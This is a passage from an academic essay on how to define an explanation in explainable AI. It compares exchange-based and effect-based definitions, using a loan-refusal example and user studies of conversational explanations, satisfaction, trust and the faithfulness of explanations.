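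Achinstein's definition requires the explainer to intend a result but not to achieve it. A clerk who gives the reasons for a refusal to someone too upset to take them in has still explained it, whereas on an effect definition the explanation has not yet happened. A clerk who makes an honest mistake has also given an explanation, though an incorrect one. But if the agency in CK's case knew that what it told her was false, it cannot have intended her to know a correct answer, so it was not explaining her score.

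Software is an awkward case for a view that requires the explainer to have intentions, since a program that prints a reason for refusing a loan may have none. One can attribute the intention to the lender who installed the program. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *From Philosophy to Interfaces*, try to do without intentions. On their reading of Achinstein, filling in the blanks of a template is not explaining, because nobody is trying to make anything understood. They propose that an explainer must also answer the standard questions a listener is likely to have but has not asked, such as why, how, when and what for. A program can answer these questions without any model of human intention.

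They tested the idea on a copy of an IBM demonstration system that refuses a loan to an invented customer, John, and gives him a short templated explanation. Half of the 97 participants whose answers they kept saw only that text, though they could search the web. The others could click on terms in it to open overviews that answered the standard questions. The second group answered significantly more of the seven test questions correctly. None of the questions was about why the system had refused John, and most were about background knowledge, such as what a credit inquiry is. The study is therefore better evidence that people learn from the overviews than that the overviews explain an output.

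### The rules of conversation

The psychologist Denis Hilton pointed out that explaining involves an explainer, something to be explained, and a listener. In his 1990 conversational model, a person first works out what caused an event and then chooses what to say about it to resolve a particular listener's puzzle. That choice follows the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. Grice grouped these rules under four headings, usually called maxims.

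| Maxim | What it requires | An answer to Applicant 1 that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Say as much as the listener needs, and no more | "Your income is low." |
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your postcode is on our list." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "We approved 4,000 loans last year." |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | The rule, printed as program code |

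People seem to adjust explanations to what the listener knows. In an experiment by Ben Slugoski and colleagues, participants explained a young man's crime to someone who already knew about either his personality or his circumstances. They tended to mention the one the listener had not heard about.

Grice's maxims also show why "Your income is low" misleads Applicant 1, although it meets every condition of Halpern's later definition. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker has told them everything they need, so they infer that low income is the only obstacle, which leads to the false belief about the debt. Grice called such an unstated message an *implicature*, and a definition based only on an answer's content cannot account for it.

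The maxims are guidance for speaking well, though, so Hilton's model helps distinguish good explanations from bad ones but doesn't define what an explanation is. An answer that breaks the maxim of manner is clumsy, but few people would deny that it is an explanation.

### Walton's dialogues and the test of understanding

The philosopher Douglas Walton included the listener's response in his model of explanation. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) summarises the model as one in which the explainer transfers understanding by saying why something happened, which fills a gap in the listener's knowledge. The dialogue has an opening stage, a middle stage for the explaining, and a closing stage in which the parties can shift to an *examination dialogue* to test whether the explanation worked.

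Such a test is stricter than asking "Do you understand?" An applicant who has heard only about the low income may sincerely answer yes. A clerk who then asks, "What would you change before applying again?" will discover the gap in the applicant's understanding. Walton uses the listener's response to judge whether an explanation succeeded, but a failed attempt can still be an explanation. His definition therefore remains an exchange definition, even though it considers effects.

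Later models record the state of the conversation in more detail. In one by Arioua and colleagues, the system keeps a list of what the listener has not yet understood, and the explanation succeeds when the list is empty. Shaheen and colleagues, who designed a dialogue for medical experts, distinguish three requests that tend to begin with "why" or "what". A speaker who accepts a claim but does not see why it is true asks for an explanation, one who doubts the claim asks for a justification, and one who does not know a term asks for a clarification. "Why did you refuse me?" can be any of the three, so a clerk might explain the rule to an applicant who is disputing its fairness and wants a justification.

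### A protocol drawn from real conversations

Walton's model was conceptual, but Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) wanted one based on how people actually explain things. For *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they collected 398 explanation dialogues: 145 from Supreme Court transcripts, 118 from interviews by journalists, 85 from conversations with chatbots, and 50 from question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. They labelled each piece of each dialogue by hand, for example as a why-question, an explanation or a counter-argument, and then looked for recurring sequences.

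The resulting protocol defines which moves each party may make. After an opening question, the explainer may either explain or ask what the question means. After an explanation, the listener may acknowledge it, ask a follow-up question or dispute it. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation, and when the argument ends, the parties can return to explaining. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue. Unlike Walton's model, the protocol has no examination stage, so the listener's acknowledgement is enough.

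To test the protocol, the team had 14 people play Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities. An AI program used an eye tracker to follow the opponent's gaze and predicted which routes the opponent would build. Players could discuss the predictions with what they thought was the program, but a hidden researcher wrote the replies using the program's output. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players ran parts of the dialogue in parallel, for instance by starting an argument before the current exchange had finished. The high figure is partly a result of the set-up, because the researcher followed the protocol throughout and only the players could depart from it.

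The same moves are enough to correct the misleading answer to Applicant 1. The applicant asks, "Why did the model refuse me?" The clerk says, "Because your income is low." The applicant, who has been offered a better job, asks, "So if I take the job and apply again, will I get the loan?" The clerk replies, "No. Your debt is also high, and either is enough for a refusal, so you would have to deal with both."

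In the protocol's terms, this exchange consists of a question, an explanation, a follow-up question and a further explanation. The follow-up is also the kind of what-if question that Woodward's definition requires an explanation to answer. The applicant's question about an intervention on income alone exposed the false implicature of the first reply and brought out the second cause. The clerk did not have to guess what the applicant planned to do.

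However, the repair depended on the applicant. Someone satisfied with the first reply would have thanked the clerk and left, and the protocol would have recorded a complete and orderly dialogue.

### Explaining as joint construction

In the models so far, the listener arrives with a question and the explainer answers it. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues argued in 2021 that everyday explaining fits this pattern less neatly. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) describes their view that the two parties build the understanding together, and that even the explanandum can change as they talk. Applicant 1 may start by asking about the refusal and then, once the clerk mentions debt, want to know why the lender counts a student loan as debt. Nobody could have identified that second question beforehand,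 because it arose during the conversation.

Monitoring and scaffolding guide such a dialogue. *Monitoring* means checking what the other person currently understands, through questions or signs such as hesitation. *Scaffolding* is help that the explainer fits to the listener's present ability, as when a teacher breaks a problem into steps that a pupil can manage. *Social Explainable AI* (Främling, Lim and Rohlfing, 2023), a report on a research meeting, adds that gestures and gaze carry some of these signals in face-to-face talk, and that the parties rely on familiar patterns of interaction.

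Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, draw the strongest conclusion about how to define explanation. They hold that in a conversation the unit of explanation is the whole sequence of turns that produced and refined an answer, including timing, tone and history. In one of their scenarios, an older woman named Margaret asks a health app what in her reports had raised concern. It replies with accurate figures on fatigue, blood pressure and missed medication. She reads them twice, is confused, and does not mention them to her doctor. The example is a good argument for better apps but a weaker one for the definition, since one could equally say that the app explained its warning badly, or that the figures were an explanation for a nurse.

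Fichtel and colleagues tested whether a language model can explain in this joint way. Participants spent up to 15 minutes learning from Llama 3.1 about a board game, black holes or the sleep cycle. Some used a version instructed only to act as an explainer, and others used one with detailed instructions to monitor and scaffold. In the 277 dialogues analysed, the detailed instructions led the model to ask more questions about what people knew and to give shorter replies, and participants sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2). Understanding improved in some cases, but the model monitored and adapted inconsistently, and it tended towards monologue under both sets of instructions. The topics were general knowledge, so the study did not test how well the model could explain an AI system's output.

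### Conversational tools

A conversational explanation tool lets people use existing XAI methods through dialogue. TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, translates a typed question into a formal query, runs the matching method on the model and reports the result. Newer tools use a large language model for the translation.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes a conversational tool that explains a heart disease classifier. If a doctor asks which factors mattered most for patient 42, the language model chooses one of twenty functions and fills in the patient's number. The tool then runs the function on the classifier and displays the output in a fixed template. To protect patients' data, the language model never receives the results. It writes only a sentence about what it is going to look up.

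Such a tool can follow the user's questions, but it can answer only those it has a function for, and it usually waits for the user to speak. By the standards of Rohlfing and colleagues, it does little monitoring or scaffolding.

### Dialogue against static explanations

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of the recent comparisons, with 306 participants and a task close to the lending case. Each participant judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their judgment. One group saw only the advice. A second could explore five kinds of explanation on a tabbed dashboard. Three more groups got the same five kinds through conversation. Two of these conversations used menus, and one of them also referred back to the features that the participant had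 relied on. The third used GPT-4 and accepted free text.

| Interface | Final accuracy | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu conversation | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% |
| Menu conversation using their criteria | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
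| GPT-4 conversation | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% |

The last column measures resistance to bad advice, which every form of explanation significantly lowered. People who could question the system were more likely to abandon a correct judgement than people who received no explanation. The GPT-4 group resisted bad advice the least, significantly less than the dashboard group, and was also the worst at identifying which features had driven the AI's advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people gained about as much from following good advice as they lost from following bad.

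According to the paper's abstract, conversation led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but neither difference was statistically significant. The finding about GPT-4 also needs some caution, because the team added that group as a follow-up and had not registered predictions about it in advance. He and colleagues suspect that fluent answers give people an *illusion of explanatory depth*, the impression that they understand a system better than they do.

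A smaller study had a more favourable result. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people static explanations of image classifiers, such as maps of the most influential regions. Participants had to pick the most accurate of three classifiers that gave the same labels but had different explanations. One group then discussed an example explanation with a chatbot trained for the purpose, another discussed it with the chatbot's untrained base model, and a control group reread the material for 15 minutes. Averaged over four explanation methods, the share of correct choices rose from 46% to 67% with the trained chatbot, from 46% to 54% with the base model, and from 45% to 47% with rereading.

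The difference between the groups was significant, but each combination of group and explanation method had only five people. The researchers also chose images for which the better classifiers gave more sensible-looking explanations, so the task measured whether people could read informative explanations. And the chatbots supplied facts that the control group never saw, so an improved leaflet containing the same facts might have worked as well as the conversation.

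Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, came closer to testing that possibility. They gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals, along with charts of how each factor affected its predictions. Half could ask a language model assistant for help reading the charts. The others had a fixed page of questions and answers on the topics the assistant was designed to handle. Participants then made new predictions without help.

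The two groups performed almost identically. Those who had used the assistant answered 50% of questions about the model correctly and found 34% of its weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for those who had used the fixed page. Their predictions were off by an average of 101 rentals, compared with 98 for the fixed-page group. Both groups predicted more accurately than the flawed model, which was off by 121. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and most people made only modest use of the help. Still, the study found no sign that dialogue adds much when someone has already written good answers to the likely questions.

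Barbu and colleagues held the content constant more strictly, since their chat tool and their dashboard used the same classifier and the same explanation methods. The sample was very small, because the team excluded five of the ten participants, all with healthcare backgrounds, for not completing the study properly. Four of the remaining five correctly identified the factor that contributed most to one patient's prediction when they used the chat tool. When they answered the same question about another patient with the dashboard, all five wrongly named the factor that mattered most across all patients. The dashboard showed both rankings side by side, and they read the wrong one. The dialogue helped here by keeping the answer tied to the question, as one would expect from van Fraassen's account. Participants found the chat clearer and easier to use but trusted the two tools about equally,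 and all three whom the team interviewed wanted a combination.

Together, the studies suggest that dialogue helps people find the part of an explanation that answers their question. They provide much less evidence that dialogue helps people judge when the system is wrong, and in the loan study it may have made people worse at this.

### Dialogue without access

An explainer can follow a dialogue protocol perfectly without knowing how the system produced its output. If the clerk who spoke to Applicant 1 had never seen the lender's rule and had guessed both replies from experience with other lenders, the applicant would have heard the same words and been just as satisfied. If the lender had dropped the debt condition the week before, the second reply would have been false, and the applicant could not have known this from the conversation. Similarly, in the Ticket to Ride experiment, a dialogue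 counted as a success for the protocol if the moves came in a legal order, whether or not the opponent was planning to build the route.

Some dialogues give the listener a justification for the system's output and do not aim to report its reasoning. Shaheen and colleagues describe one by Prakken and Ratsma, in which one side defends a classifier's output by citing a similar case with the same outcome, and the other side attacks with counterexamples or points out differences between the cases. The explanation succeeds if the defender has a winning strategy.

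Listeners cannot easily notice the difference. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He cannot tell whether those remarks shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant used them to construct a reason afterwards. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some evidence that people do not detect when a reason was constructed afterwards, although it tested written explanations, not dialogues. Participants rated explanations generated independently, after the fact, as the most helpful for understanding how an AI had reached its answer, and the model's own reasoning traces as the least helpful.

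Users may not know which system they are asking about. When asked to describe the predictive model, one of the five participants in the heart disease study named the language model that ran the chat. The explanation was not false, because the displayed results still came from the classifier, but a doctor with that belief would be judging the reliability of the wrong program.

The better versions of the exchange definition do restrict content. Van Fraassen requires a true and relevant answer, and Grice's maxim of quality forbids the clerk's guesses. Achinstein's conditions rule out a liar, but not a clerk who sincerely relies on an outdated manual. In Achinstein's sense, that clerk still explains the refusal, though incorrectly. Identifying the error requires comparing the clerk's answer with the lender's rule, and the form of the conversation doesn't help with that.

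### Explanation without dialogue

The definition also has trouble with explanations that go only one way. A letter telling Applicant 1 that income and debt were both obstacles contains everything that the four-turn conversation brought out. If an explanation requires an actual exchange of turns, only the conversation explained the refusal, which is hard to believe. The EU court in CK's case treated the right to an explanation as one that a concise written account could satisfy.

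Sovrano and Vitali raise the same problem with the example of a university lecture. Students who know nothing about a subject cannot ask a question about it, yet the lecturer explains it to them. Sovrano and Vitali treat the lecture as an answer to questions the students would have asked if they had known how. The letter can likewise count as an answer to the question its writer expects a refused applicant to have. Van Fraassen's and Achinstein's definitions already allow this, since neither requires the listener to say anything.

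This lets the letter count as an explanation but weakens the idea of an exchange, because the listener may now exist only in the writer's imagination. Some cases remain difficult. Suppose the lender's software automatically records which conditions each applicant met, and the programmer added the record only to measure the program's memory use. An auditor later reads in Applicant 1's file that income and debt both triggered the refusal. The auditor has learned why the model refused the loan, although nobody wrote the entry to explain anything.

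## Explanation as whatever makes a user understand

The auditor who learned from a software log why the model refused Applicant 1 received no explanation in Achinstein's sense, because nobody had tried to give one. Under the effect definition, the log entry counts as an explanation once the auditor understands the refusal, because that definition depends only on what the audience comes to understand or be able to do.

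The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave this idea a general form. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, summarise his view as defining an explanation by its function. An explanation is whatever produces the right kind of understanding in the right circumstances, just as a corkscrew is whatever gets corks out of bottles, however it is made. The definition therefore doesn't restrict what an explanation contains. Someone who asks why cheetahs can run at 120 km/h might hear about their muscles, the speed of their prey or the history of the species. Each answer is valid, and the best one depends on who is asking and why.

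### Explanatory pragmatism

For Nyrup and Robinson, who write about AI in medicine, the right kind of understanding is the ability to draw relevant inferences. We would hesitate to say that someone understands computers if they know many facts from a computing textbook but can't work out that a machine stopped because its hard disk broke. Which inferences are relevant depends on the purpose. In one example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

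Their definition of explainability, which they call explanatory pragmatism, has these parts:

- **A context, C.** This is the conversation in which someone claims that something is or isn't explainable. It determines which purposes matter.
- **A phenomenon, P,** such as a model or one of its outputs.
- **An explainer, S,** who may be a person or a program.
- **An audience, A.**
- **Inferences about P** that A has to be able to draw to achieve the purposes that matter in C.

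In context C, S can explain P to A to the extent that S can give A information that enables A to draw those inferences. Explainability is therefore a matter of degree, and it has no definite value until someone specifies an audience and a purpose. The lending case shows how the required information varies:

| Audience | Purpose | Inference needed | Information that enables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | Get the loan | A higher income alone will not be enough | Low income and high debt each lead to refusal |
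| Applicant 2 | Get the loan | A higher income will not help at all | A listed postcode leads to refusal whatever the income |
| Auditor | Find indirect discrimination | Two people who differ only in postcode can get different outputs | The postcode condition |

Someone other than the audience can set the purposes an explanation must serve. If legislators think refused applicants should be able to challenge a decision, the lender has to enable the inferences a challenge requires, even for an applicant who only wants to forget the matter. Nyrup and Robinson count this as an advantage. People who disagree about whether a system is explainable may really disagree about what its users should be able to do, and under this definition they have to state that disagreement explicitly.

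Nyrup and Robinson also list five obstacles to drawing the necessary inferences. The explainer may keep information secret, as the credit agency did with CK. The audience may not know the technical terms, or the model may be too complex to reason about. The other two obstacles concern how the model relates to the world. Suppose a program predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the rule that activity in certain pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule matches nothing that people recognise in the street. If the pixels show a car park in another part of the city, people know what the rule refers to but not why it matters. If they show the turn-off to a main road leading to the junction, people can also judge whether the program will stay reliable when roadworks divert the traffic. Under a causal definition, all three rules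 count equally as explanations, since each correctly states what makes the program predict a jam.

A medical example shows why the purpose has to be explicit. Researchers in Beijing built a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness, using a linear formula with nine inputs, such as the patient's age and the activity in particular brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson judge the model highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to build on the work, because the formula is easy to compare with earlier findings. They regard a physician's decisions about whether to adopt the model and how to treat a patient as separate purposes that need their own assessment.

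The definition puts no limit on purposes, so Kitcher and Salmon's astrology objection to van Fraassen applies to it too. Suppose an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma. The patient's relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose of the explanation is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness. An account of how the stars affected the patient would then be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people rarely have only that purpose, and that the astrological account fails once accuracy matters too. They add that a critic can call it paternalistic and potentially manipulative to give relatives only a coherent story, and they think this criticism is stronger than denying that astrology ever explains. This gives critics grounds to object, but the definition itself rules out the astrological account only if someone includes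 accuracy among the purposes.

A 2026 definition from requirements engineering, the part of software development that specifies what a system must do, requires explanations to be accurate. Leue and colleagues first define an explanation leniently, as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand what is being explained, in a given context and with a given goal. They then add that the information must be provably correct and its contribution to understanding measurable. One of their reasons is an invented case in which an emergency driver asks a traffic system for a safe route through a junction and needs the answer to be right. They concede that correctness is not strictly necessary for an explanation, but regard explanations based on false information as undesirable. The lender could prove an explanation correct by consulting its rule, but the developer of a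 neural network would seldom have a description of the system that allowed a similar proof.

### Judging the act and judging its result

The exchange definition and the effect definition both refer to a listener, but they use different criteria. Philosophers of language, following J. L. Austin, distinguish what a speaker does in saying something (an *illocutionary* act) from what the speaker brings about by saying it (a *perlocutionary* act). "The ice is thin" can be a warning even if a skater ignores it, but it frightens the skater only if the skater becomes afraid. Achinstein treats explaining as an illocutionary act, like warning, while the effect definition treats it as a perlocutionary act, like frightening, so that a speaker has explained something only if the listener understands it.

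If a text counts as an explanation only if it makes the user understand, nobody can check whether it qualifies before the user reads it. Before posting a letter to a refused applicant, a lender can check that it correctly answers the question the applicant is likely to have, but not that the applicant will understand it. This definition is therefore awkward in law, where lenders need to know in advance what they must send, and where a court might have to assess a letter that the applicant threw away unopened. It suits teaching better, since a teacher can test the pupils and try again with those who did not understand.

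Nyrup and Robinson avoid part of the problem by asking what the information would do for an audience that paid attention and made an effort. On their view, an unread letter can still be a good explanation. The representative in Leue and colleagues' definition helps in a similar way, because a lender could test the letter on people with the same background as its applicants. But the test would only predict how Applicant 1 will react, and the lender would have to decide what to measure.

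### How researchers measure understanding

Human-computer interaction is the field that studies how people use computer systems, and its researchers evaluate explanations by their effects on users. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of user studies, describe several kinds of measure that earlier reviews had identified. Four of them would work like this in the lending case:

| Measure | What participants do | Example for Applicant 1 |
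|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation | Say whether the letter was detailed enough |
| Mental model | Show how they think the system works | Predict the output if only the income rose |
| Trust | Rate the system, or choose whether to rely on it | Say whether the model judges applicants well |
| Task performance | Do something with the explanation's help | Make a successful application |

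Satisfaction is the easiest to measure. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), a study of explanations for image classifiers, reproduces a questionnaire with seven statements. Participants rate how much they agree that they understand how the AI makes its decision and that the explanations are satisfying, detailed enough and complete. They also rate whether the explanations help them predict the AI's decisions, judge its accuracy and know when to trust it. Even the ratings for understanding and prediction measure only what participants believe they can do.

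To test a mental model, researchers often ask participants to predict the system's outputs on new inputs. An explanation's *simulatability* is how well people can make these predictions with its help. Researchers may also ask participants to describe the system's rule in words.

It matters which measure the effect definition uses, because experiments since about 2020 have repeatedly found that people who score well on one measure don't also score well on the others.

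### Preference, trust and the detection of errors

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of testing the same explanations. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether the fat content of each was above a certain percentage. The system was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar meals with known fat content, and others listed the ingredients the system had recognised.

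In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the system's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), but 62% said they would prefer to work with the system that showed similar meals. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the system's advice, and 63% of those who saw both kinds of explanation preferred the lists of ingredients. People also trusted the ingredient lists more, but when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48% of the time with those lists, compared with 63% with similar meals.

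The researchers suspect the reversal occurred because people who must predict a system's decisions have to put effort into studying its explanations, while people making their own decisions can skip them. The team repeated both experiments with nearly the same design and got the same main results. Under an effect definition based on prediction, the two kinds of explanation would therefore have counted as equal, although one was much more useful for spotting bad advice.

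Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, asked whether explanations help people and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits had used systems far more accurate than their users, so the users would have done even better by always accepting the advice. In one of these studies, by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimating house prices were off by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model alone was off by $200,000.

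Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that participants who could see how a simple model used its few inputs were better at predicting its outputs but less able to detect and correct its large mistakes. Whether displaying the model's workings counts as a success therefore depends on whether users are tested on prediction or on error detection.

Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's advice and its level of confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced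 the advice were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different.

The other tasks gave the same overall result. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the advice was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, one type of explanation helped people when the system erred, perhaps because its mistakes were obvious. Participants' opinions again differed from their performance. On the beer reviews, 70% found the system's help useful when an expert had written the explanations, compared with 57% when the system showed only its confidence, but the expert's explanations did not make them significantly more accurate.

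Buçinca and colleagues had found that explanations did improve decisions, from 68% correct to 74%. But their comparison group saw advice without any indication of confidence, which made it easier for explanations to show a benefit. Even with explanations, people did slightly worse than the system alone. The later loan experiment by He and colleagues supports the warning from Bansal's team about accepting bad advice.

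Judging explanations by how much users trust the system can also favor misleading ones. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more after seeing misleading explanations than after seeing truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Empty explanations

One test case for satisfaction is the *placebic explanation*, which has the form of an explanation but tells people nothing new. The name comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. They found that people will grant a small favour, such as letting someone use a photocopier, for an empty reason like "because I have to make copies", but want a better reason when the favour is large.

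*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews similar studies of AI systems. In one by Eiband and colleagues, explanations increased people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices, and empty explanations increased it as much as real ones. Chromik and colleagues found that people overrated their understanding after seeing explanations of individual outputs, and lowered their ratings after taking a test. Nourani and colleagues, however, found that people shown meaningful heatmaps, offered as explanations of an image classifier, differed significantly in confidence from those shown meaningless ones.

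In their own experiment, Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age to claim Social Security, the state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answer after each. One third received no explanation of that answer, one third an empty explanation, and one third an informative one. For a person who should wait until 70, the empty text said that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefit in the long run. The informative text said that the person would live long and should therefore claim late to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then worked through ten new cases without help.

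| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Informative | 2.52 years |

The informative group did significantly better than the empty group. It also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than the group without explanations, although its advantage in years of error fell just short of significance. Yet satisfaction with the assistant was the same, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, whether its explanations were informative or empty, so if satisfaction is the measure, the sentence about claiming at 70 explains as well as the one about living long.

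Some of the ratings were modestly correlated with accuracy. People who felt that the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors, as did people who thought the explanations had helped them understand. The experiment has limited bearing on explanations of AI systems, because the informative texts taught people how pensions work rather than how a model had processed its inputs.

Explanations that state causes can also score poorly on user satisfaction. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people gave counterfactual explanations 27.8 points in total on a satisfaction questionnaire and causal explanations 22.8. They were less satisfied with the causal explanations than other participants were with no explanation.

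Researchers still rely on such ratings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI system better, and trusted it more, when a language model added written explanations to visual ones. The rise in perceived understanding accounted for part of the rise in trust. Text with no real content can also raise trust, so these results do not show whether the participants could do anything they couldn't do before.

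Explanations can look less helpful when studies test what users are able to do. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared four conditions: no explanation, scores for the importance of each feature, counterfactuals with a single value, and counterfactuals with an interval of values. Participants estimated both the true answer and the AI's prediction. Only the intervals significantly improved understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This fits Buijsman's idea of explanatory depth, because an interval answers more what-if questions than a single value does.

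### Predicting a system without knowing its rule

Prediction looks like a sounder basis for the effect definition than satisfaction, since feeling that you understand a system isn't enough to predict its outputs reliably. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how prediction depends on an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it reflects what produced the output.

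The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes. A peak or valley added to one section of each curve determined its class, but the curve also had random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part that had supposedly determined the output. For one group, the heatmap covered the right section exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it was in the right place. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

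| Heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy (chance is 50%) | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 63% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 53% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100%, and lowering the figure to 55% made no further meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, and many others did little better than chance. On Wilkenfeld's definition, the same heatmap could be an explanation for the successful participants and not for the rest, unless "the right circumstances" include some skill that the others lacked.

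The two tests of the mental model also gave different results. Of the 23 people who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, only 12 could describe the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Some may have found the pattern hard to put into words, and others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the system's rule. Nyrup and Robinson could say that predicting well is enough for someone who only needs to anticipate outputs, while an auditor who must report the rule needs to be able to describe it.

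People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor measure of either ability. When the heatmap was shifted to 55%, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. Ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. Baer and colleagues note that XAI researchers widely use the satisfaction questionnaire these items came from, but psychologists have not validated it. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether the inaccurate ones misled people or merely failed to help.

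### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

An accurate explanation can also produce false beliefs about matters it doesn't cover. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, a study from September 2026, investigated this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning, using three explanations of the score of an applicant called Alex:

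- **Feature importance** showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered the score.
- **A counterfactual** showed the smallest set of changes that would have led to a better score.
- **Response curves** showed how Alex's score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same.

For each explanation, the interviewer asked which facts had mattered most, whether a certain fact had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and what Alex could do to reach a higher score. No explanation contained the answers to all four questions. Participants generally read the displayed information correctly, but when it didn't include the answer, they seldom noticed and made an assumption that let them supply one. Seven of the nine took the facts in the counterfactual to be the most important causes of the original score. All nine judged importance from the shape of the response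 curves, which doesn't show it. Four inferred from feature importance how a fact would have to change to improve the score. This is also a mistake, because even if a fact lowered the score, a higher value wouldn't necessarily raise it.

More information did not reliably correct these beliefs. When participants saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to keep relying on a favourite and to treat any agreement with the others as confirmation. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed to correct the original mistake, because it never said why the earlier explanation could not answer the question.

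The team then tested 316 people online. Each saw either feature importance or response curves and answered ten questions. Six could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had previously used a chatbot that pointed out when a question went beyond the explanation. Others had used a version that also supplied a second explanation containing the answer. Nobody could use a chatbot during the test.

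| Preparation | Unanswerable questions recognised, feature importance | Unanswerable questions recognised, response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a brief note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that states the limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who had used the fuller chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, so their improvement did not come just from a habit of answering "cannot tell". They had spent more time on the study than people without a chatbot, which may account for some of their advantage. But the two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time, and people with the fuller version still did clearly better. The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they rated the explanation to understand, although they differed greatly in what they had understood.

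If Xuan and colleagues had asked only about information that the explanations contained, they would have found fairly good understanding and missed most of the false beliefs. Those beliefs also concerned things people wanted to know. The team used a language model to classify participants' questions to the chatbots, and it classified 77.5% as seeking something the displayed explanation could not provide. On Nyrup and Robinson's account, feature importance might explain Alex's score to someone who wants to know what mattered most, but not to someone who wants to know what to change. The second person may not realise that it hasn't explained the score to them.

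### A false explanation for Applicant 2

Suppose the lender tells Applicant 2, "Your income was too low." This is false, because the income was acceptable and the postcode alone caused the refusal. Applicant 2 understands the sentence, finds it plausible and is satisfied.

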